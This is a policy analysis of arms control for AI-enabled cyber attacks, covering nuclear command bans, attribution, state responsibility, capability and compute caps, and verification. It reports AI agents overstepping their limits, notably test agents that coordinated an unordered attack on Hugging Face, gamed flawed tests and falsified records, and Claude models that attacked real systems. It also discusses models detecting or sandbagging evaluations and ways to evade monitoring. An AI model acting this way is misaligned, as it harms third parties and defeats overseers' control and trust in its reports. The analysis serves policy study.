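This has two weaknesses. A response in kind would be another intrusion into nuclear command, so it would create the danger the ban was supposed to prevent. The victim may also fail to notice the first intrusion. In Acton's most extreme example, a government learns that someone has sabotaged its missiles only when it tries to launch them. That would fail Nitze's test, which requires detection in time to respond.

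Acton argues that such agreements can still change behaviour, citing a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that neither country would steal commercial secrets through cyber operations to help its companies. In 2018 an American intelligence centre assessed that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement. Acton concludes that China largely, though not completely, stopped this kind of theft. One assessment cannot show that the agreement caused the decline, but the United States could at least observe the decline from its own companies' networks.

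### What attribution can establish

Since nobody can inspect cyber weapons beforehand, states would have to rely on attribution, which means finding out who carried out an operation. Investigators begin with the damage and the software left behind. They compare the software, accounts and servers with those from earlier operations, which may point to a known group. They then have to connect that group to a government, often with secret intelligence that other countries cannot check.

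Each step can mislead them. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics, attackers planted false clues that pointed to North Korea, and investigators eventually traced the operation to Russia. Perkovich and colleagues also report that Russian hackers took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries.

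Investigators took time to correct these mistakes. The American government publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures after about four weeks. It took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in June 2017. Officials may have reached their conclusions earlier in private, but AsiaOne's experts expect leaders to have only minutes in a nuclear crisis.

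A ban by means also requires investigators to establish what part AI played in an attack. They may manage this if the attacker rented a model from a company. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model against 30 companies and government agencies with little human involvement. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform. A government that runs a model on its own computers keeps the only records. Tracing decisions to people is also becoming harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a network in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety AI agents each.

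The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for drones would not solve this problem. A government accused of letting a drone fire by itself can produce the record of a human order, because everyone already knows that its drone attacked. But governments usually deny responsibility for cyber attacks, and producing the order would prove that the government had carried out the attack, even though it would clear it of using an autonomous agent.

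A treaty should therefore ban intrusions into nuclear command whether or not they involve AI. The accuser would not have to prove that AI was used, and the victim has the same reason to be alarmed either way. The requirement for a human order would work better as a domestic standard, which a country's own inspectors could check against its internal records.

### A joint investigation body

An accusation would be more convincing if someone independent of the victim confirmed it. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate cyber attacks and publish evidence of which states were behind them. A RAND Corporation report that year, *Stateless Attribution*, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts without government representatives, so that no state could block its findings.

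Such a body could be useful after an attack on a power grid. Many people would already know about the failure, private companies would hold much of the evidence, and the attacked country's government might want outsiders to confirm its accusation. Investigators could state their confidence in each step and publish the parts other experts could check. The body would still depend on governments for intercepted communications, and on the accused state for access to the computers the attack came from.

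A joint body would be much less useful for nuclear command. To prove an intrusion, the victim would have to show foreign experts which system the intruder entered, how they got in and perhaps how the system works. Few governments would agree to that, so disputes about nuclear command would probably stay between the two governments concerned. The body would also work too slowly to stop a crisis, though its findings could affect what happened afterwards.

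### AI agents in real systems

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems without anyone ordering them to. In July OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of many agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

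The agents began communicating on 8 July, started the attack on the 11th and had mostly stopped by the end of the 12th. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. It used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

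Even with this help, the investigators were missing a small part of the activity, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated. Investigators of a hostile state's agents would not get the cooperation that OpenAI gave, and might have only the victim's evidence.

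In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude entered other organisations' systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped after identifying its environment as real, but it continued in most repetitions of the scenario.

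The models did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercises. Even so, a search of about 141,000 records missed a break-in from January, and Anthropic identified it only in August. A government could likewise be unaware of an attack by one of its own AI agents and honestly deny it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models attacked real targets. In July it said this seemed to be because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Under a treaty that depended on an agent's intentions, foreign investigators would have to settle a question that the developer, with all the records, had answered in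 two different ways within two months.

Governments run such tests too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cyber test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed.

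### Responsibility for an attack nobody ordered

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Under the articles, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Its officials' conduct is attributable to it even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

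The most sensible reading is that an AI agent is equipment, not an official, and that its actions count as conduct of the agency that runs it. Otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by replacing its hackers with software. On this reading, Britain would be responsible for the model's actions in the institute's test if they breached one of Britain's obligations.

The UN norm on critical infrastructure is voluntary and covers only intentional damage. Governments also disagree about whether entering a computer in another country without permission is by itself a breach of international law. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it.

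The attack on Hugging Face is different because OpenAI is a private company. Under the commission's articles, the United States would be responsible for the attack only if the company had acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government had later adopted the conduct as its own. The United States might also have a duty to act if it knew that someone was using its territory to harm another state. A military contractor is an intermediate case. If a state's army hired a company to run cyber agents, the state would probably be responsible for an operation under its control even if the agents ignored part of their instructions.

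The wording of a ban could largely determine whether it covers attacks that an AI agent carries out without orders. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "with the intent to cause harm" would give a government a defence whenever its agent acted unexpectedly. Sisson's rule would not, because it specifically forbids attacks that no person ordered. A ban that listed protected targets and did not mention intent would apply whether or not a person ordered the attack.

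It seems better to make states responsible for every agent that their armed forces, intelligence services and contractors run. A state could not then excuse an attack by blaming the AI. However, a government facing automatic blame may hide an accident that it would otherwise have reported. The treaty could reduce this risk by limiting how the victim may respond if the responsible state gives a prompt warning, stops the agent, hands over its records and pays for the damage.

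Perkovich and colleagues suggest a further commitment that would cover private companies. Each government would control anyone who acts under its direction, operates from its territory or uses capabilities it developed, and would restrain allies over which it has considerable influence. American experts saw a shared interest in this, but Chinese experts doubted it was feasible in the political climate of the time. The commitment would probably require governments to supervise companies' cyber tests, including how companies isolate the agents and keep records that the agents cannot change. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A rule requiring isolation would have prevented the British incident only if it also forbade testers to connect an agent deliberately.

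## A cap on the cyber skills an AI system may have

A capability cap forbids building, releasing or using an AI system that scores above a stated level in tests of a dangerous skill. It would limit the skills themselves, whereas a rule on isolating cyber tests would only make accidents less likely. Because the cap applies before anyone uses the system, investigators don't have to trace an attack to enforce it, but they do have to know that the system exists and measure what it can do.

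### From a test score to a legal consequence

To write a cap, legislators first name the skill, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. They then set a level, perhaps success in one attempt out of ten on a specified simulated network. They also decide when the test takes place, since a developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do. Finally, they attach a legal consequence:

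- The developer may not release the model, and under the strictest version must delete it.
- The developer may give access only to approved users, such as firms that protect hospital networks.
- The government takes custody of the model and decides who uses it.

Giving security agencies custody of the most capable hacking systems might protect the public from criminals, but it is a poor form of arms control because these are the agencies that rival governments fear most.

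AI companies already follow similar steps under their own policies. OpenAI rates a model's cyber skills as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working code to exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

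OpenAI still released the model, announcing in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The company relied on safeguards, so its threshold works more like a standard than a cap. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would get through about 83 per cent of the time, unless the company noticed and closed the account. A government that holds its own copy of a model can remove the safeguards.

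Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, give companies' own policies some legal force. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy think tank FPF, compares the laws with a federal draft of June 2026. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds and can revise them. In September, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

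### What the British tests measured

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs practise attacks. Designers usually leave a way in deliberately, but the builders of Zero Energy did not, and specialists reviewed its security. A model therefore had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about.

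In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, Faisal (2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, and expected it to resist the models for some time.

The table includes results from two older ranges, which *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported earlier in 2026.

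| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones: a 32-step attack on a corporate network | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
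| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute put the model's median cost at $168.

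The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Testing without safeguards still makes sense for a cap, because a government or someone who stole the model could remove them.

The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation. The security company Irregular also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model scored 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent for avoiding detection, up from 51 per cent.

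The institute said its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's skills did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The findings are compatible because the evaluators tested different systems, but OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends on the word "hardened". A company can decide for itself what that word means, but if a regulator blocked a product worth billions, lawyers would argue about the meaning for years, and so would governments under a treaty.

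A treaty could avoid the adjective by naming tests in an annex, but tests go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, a cap based on the original test could not distinguish this model from a much better one. Governments would have to update the annex regularly, reopening the negotiation each time.

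### Three American proposals

In late 2026 members of Congress put forward three proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models. None of the proposals has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who would test the models and what a developer would have to show.

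| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised outline released 19 November | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
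| Main condition | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, held by the commerce secretary |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a capability cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Because these bounds would limit only the rate of growth, a model could still reach any level eventually. The act would also create civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

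An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law can regulate dangerous models without being triggered by a test score. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published in July, it covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill itself, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under these definitions, a model that broke into Zero Energy every time would not automatically meet a legal threshold, because somebody would still have to argue that the same skill could cause harm on that scale.

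The July version also based developers' duties on their size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer would need a yearly independent audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A small company with a model unusually good at hacking could therefore avoid the audit.

All three proposals need competent testers. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier federal plan for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist, and expected them to take years to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is overstated, because the British institute, a government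 body, also tests models. However, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. Another 18 months of progress at that pace could make the first official standards obsolete before they took effect. The White House is moving faster and has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

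### Military and intelligence models

The American proposals focus on companies. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not mention military or intelligence use when they announced it. FRONTIER's July summary defined a developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model of the required size. A company that sells models to both the public and the Pentagon would meet that definition, but an intelligence agency that trained a model for its own hackers probably would not. Defence authorisation law could fill this gap.

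The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The exclusion exists, according to the preamble, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The Act does cover commercial models that an army also buys. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, which can include offensive cyber skills. A model that a European army built solely to attack enemy networks would fall outside the Act, and no treaty yet provides the international rules that the preamble refers to.

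### A cap between rival states

An international cap would have to bind governments' own models, because governments are the most likely attackers. The treaty would also have to specify the level of skill at which the cap applies. If it chose success on Zero Energy, the United States would need to withdraw a product that paying customers already use. If it chose a higher level, negotiators would have to define a skill that no model has yet shown, and someone would have to build a test for it.

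A cap would also limit defenders, because a model that cannot find a way into a hospital's network cannot warn the hospital about it. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes AI finding flaws in the connected devices that critical infrastructure relies on. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that Wiz, a Google subsidiary, has used AI to look for weaknesses in railways and hospitals and offers infrastructure operators free scans.

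Restricting access would address much of this problem. A developer could give a new model to defenders a few months before anyone else, so that they could fix the worst flaws first. This works reasonably well against criminals but does little between states, because a government's defenders and attackers often work for the same agency, and inspectors could not tell from a test score which of them was using the model.

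A model also scores better when testers give it good tools, more computing power and more attempts. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each run. It would fail all twelve runs of a test about 54 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup>), so the testers would probably report that it lacked the skill. An attacker who made 100 runs would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4 per cent). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, the attacker would spend $16,800, which any government could afford.

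A treaty could deal with this by fixing the tools and budget used in testing, and by setting the limit well below the level of skill that worries its drafters. It could also count partial progress, because a model that regularly completes 25 steps of a 32-step attack may soon complete the remaining seven with better tools. A wide safety margin will sometimes forbid harmless models, and developers will object.

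A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, for example because nobody on the network logs in or sends email. Its owner could also train it to fail. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only while they lasted, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions on the road. AI testers could copy a working network with its ordinary traffic, or briefly retrain the model on examples of successful attacks, which often reveals a hidden skill. Retraining requires much deeper access than sending the model questions, and a rival state would be reluctant to give it. The law can also require developers to report what they notice themselves. FPF points out that the two state laws count some cases of a model deceiving its developer as safety incidents, whereas the June federal draft did not.

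Inspectors cannot test a model they don't know exists. Within one country, the SAFE AI Act sensibly addresses this by putting evaluators inside companies and testing models before internal use, so that a developer cannot avoid the rule by never releasing the model. Staff could also report violations. Neither method would work in a foreign intelligence agency, whose employees would risk prison for talking to inspectors. Other governments might detect the computing used to train the model, but that would show only that something large exists, not what it can do.

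Finally, a cap cannot stop people from using a model that has already spread. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. A treaty could require testing before the weights leave secure computers and set rules for protecting them from theft, but these measures would not work against a copy that someone had already stolen or published. The best argument for a cap is therefore that it delays the next, more capable model, which helps only if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cyber agency responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

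### How one state might test another's model

Suppose the United States and China agreed to test each other's most capable models once a quarter. It might work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the type of network, the tools and the computing budget. Each then builds its own test networks in secret, so that the other cannot train a model on them.
2. The host loads the model onto isolated computers in its own building, with the safeguards off.
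3. The visitors install a test network and watch the model attack it. They do not handle the weights, and guards check that no storage device leaves the room.
4. The visitors keep a hash of the weights, as inspectors would for a drone's launcher code, to check at later visits that the host is still using the version they tested.
5. The host declares every significant update, and the visitors return to test it.

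The visitors would have no proof that the host had brought its best model or, as with a drone, that the computers were running the file that matched the hash. The host would see the test network during the visit, so the visitors could use each network only once. Running a test costs a few hundred dollars, but experts need five months to build a network like Zero Energy. If the model succeeded, both governments would learn a new way into software that their companies might use, so they would need to agree beforehand to tell the software's makers.

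Allied governments have tried parts of this with the developers' cooperation. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, including their cyber skills. The Zero Energy report shows that a developer will let a government test a model without safeguards. The institute also found that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first on the same range, which shows why retesting matters. No rival governments are known to have tested each other's models, and no intelligence agency is known to have let foreign inspectors examine its own.

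Quarterly visits would probably be too slow for a state's secret models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra passed every run it completed, so a single new model could take a country from well below the cap to well above it. That model might then need only hours to break into a network, and if the attack was the first evidence of a violation, the cap would fail Nitze's test. A cap on commercial models has better prospects because companies have to announce their products to win customers, and foreign testers can then buy access, though only with the safeguards on.

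## A cap on the computing used to train AI

Some researchers propose capping training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A government can hide how well a model hacks, but it would struggle to hide the thousands of specialised chips used to train the most capable models. Inspectors would therefore count chips and check what they are being used for, rather than measure the skills of a rival's secret models.

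In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such a limit in a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. Their treaty would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its rules would bind armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as companies, although military AI did not prompt the draft. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

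### What the draft would require

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

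The ban would start below the level that leading developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The July version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress used a threshold a hundred times higher than the ban's, and used it only to decide which developers had extra duties. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can predict what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

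A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

To make these limits checkable, the treaty would require states to register chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a list of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their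 chips and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. This would be easier because a few companies dominate the industry. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them.

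The most unusual articles restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

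The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that controls the technical body. Any party could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If the council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to check each other, which they are expected to do under the draft anyway.

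The cap would cover military data centres, which the European Union's AI Act exempts. At sensitive sites the technical body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but argue that someone would still have to confirm that these sites are not doing dangerous work. The compromise is probably necessary to get any nuclear power to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat could use the sites where inspectors have less access.

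### The arithmetic of a hidden training run

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, times the length of the run. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, because it spends time waiting for data. Then 1,000 chips running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, perform:

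1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Sixteen such chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed and use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles their speed.

The table applies the slower assumption to clusters of different sizes. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling. The last column shows how soon after the treaty's first day the authors aim to have such clusters registered.

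| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Power | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 0.7 megawatts | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10 months | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their size, electrical substations and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Missing a few of the smallest clusters would matter less, because a state using 16 chips would need years to train a model like those its rivals already had.

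Mid-sized clusters are the difficult cases. A thousand chips could break the cap in a month and would cost roughly $30 million, which is very little for a defence ministry. The paper does not count on electricity monitoring to reveal a cluster of that size, so inspectors would depend on sales records, visits and informants. Sales records have a large gap because, by the paper's estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

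A state could also divide 1,000 chips among 63 sites of 16 chips or fewer and train one model across all of them. The draft prohibits both this and research into improving the method. Training across ordinary internet links is slow, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts progress in distributed training among the main threats to verification. It recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because a state could spread training across many small ones.

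At the other end of the table, a declared site with 100,000 chips could cross the threshold in less than a day. Monthly inspections would be useless there, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

Exceeding the cap would not by itself win a war. If a model that gave a decisive military advantage needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the cap, the same 100,000 chips would have to run for nearly ten months to train it. If monitors noticed in the first weeks, other states would have time to respond, so the cap could pass Nitze's test, which a cap on cyber skills would probably fail. They would have that time only because the cap is so far below the dangerous level, and the time shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

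### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of checking how a state uses its AI chips. Each, if fully developed, would have to establish that the state's declarations are true, that the declared work is allowed, that its known data centres are doing nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. The paper calls the methods layers because each could catch what another missed.

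The layers are designed to detect training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for three months would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nine times the draft treaty's cap. A state could therefore break the treaty with a run too small for some of these methods to detect reliably.

**Security features inside the chips.** A chip could be designed to start only with approved system software and to sign a record of each job, naming the code and data used. This would reveal more than any other layer because it observes the computation directly. However, a state that found a flaw in the chip could forge the records, and flaws have been frequent. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Fixing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing millions of chips; at $30,000 each, 4 million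 would cost $120 billion. The inspecting state may also distrust the company that made the chip. The UK AI Security Institute has tried existing features in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues do not expect the current or next generation of chips to withstand attack by a determined state.

**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the job the operator declared. Both sides could examine a tap's design more easily than an AI chip's, and some versions could be added to existing data centres. A tap misses traffic on connections it cannot reach, and inspectors cannot read encrypted traffic without the key. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware beside the chips for taps to capture all the traffic between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)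 proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence about declared clusters but would not help them find undeclared ones.

Inspectors would use sensors to measure something physical, such as the electricity each chip uses, and would repeat random parts of the declared work on computers they trust. If the declared work explained only half the electricity, the operator would have to account for the rest. The method has a margin of error, within which a state could hide a smaller training run. It also requires a computing centre that inspectors trust to give honest results and the inspected state trusts not to leak its models, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

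**Whistleblowers.** Staff could report hidden chips or false declarations through a protected channel. Training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A state could still use a small, loyal and closely watched team to make leaks less likely.

Inspectors would interview engineers, technicians and managers separately and check their answers for contradictions. The method is simple and has been used for decades in other fields, but it fails if staff lie convincingly.

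A state's intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks without the other state's consent. But their findings are hard to share, and a third country may not believe them.

States could start using the last three layers soon, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. The last three all depend on many people knowing about a violation, and fewer people would know if AI did more of the engineering.

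### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

Engineers have begun to test the sensor layer, with mixed results. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much secret work an operator could do without raising the electricity reading above what the declared work might explain. The energy used by each operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for secret work.

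From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, researchers calculated that an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. That is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule they designed to keep total energy unchanged hid at least 41 per cent. When the inspector could repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, and other restrictions applied, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent.

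Although 5.9 per cent would be a good result for most purposes, in a data centre with 100,000 chips it equals the work of 5,900 chips, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five days. A fixed cap is therefore hardest to enforce inside the largest declared sites, even though they are the easiest to find.

Inspectors could instead monitor the pattern of electric current a chip draws, much as they might with a drone's processor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts. A program learned that pattern and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

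That approach needs no examples of cheating. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson describes, programs learned to distinguish AI training from other computing. The programs were right 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but one detected only 43 per cent of AI training disguised by a method it had not learned.

The weak point of Kimpson's method is the original recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. An operator who secretly trained a model during that session could teach the monitor to accept training. In a test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, without causing extra alarms. The test used one chip and a very small model. At the same rate of false alarms, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look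 for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

It may be easier to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering text prompts send out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. The draft treaty would allow such limits. If inspectors had no way to verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

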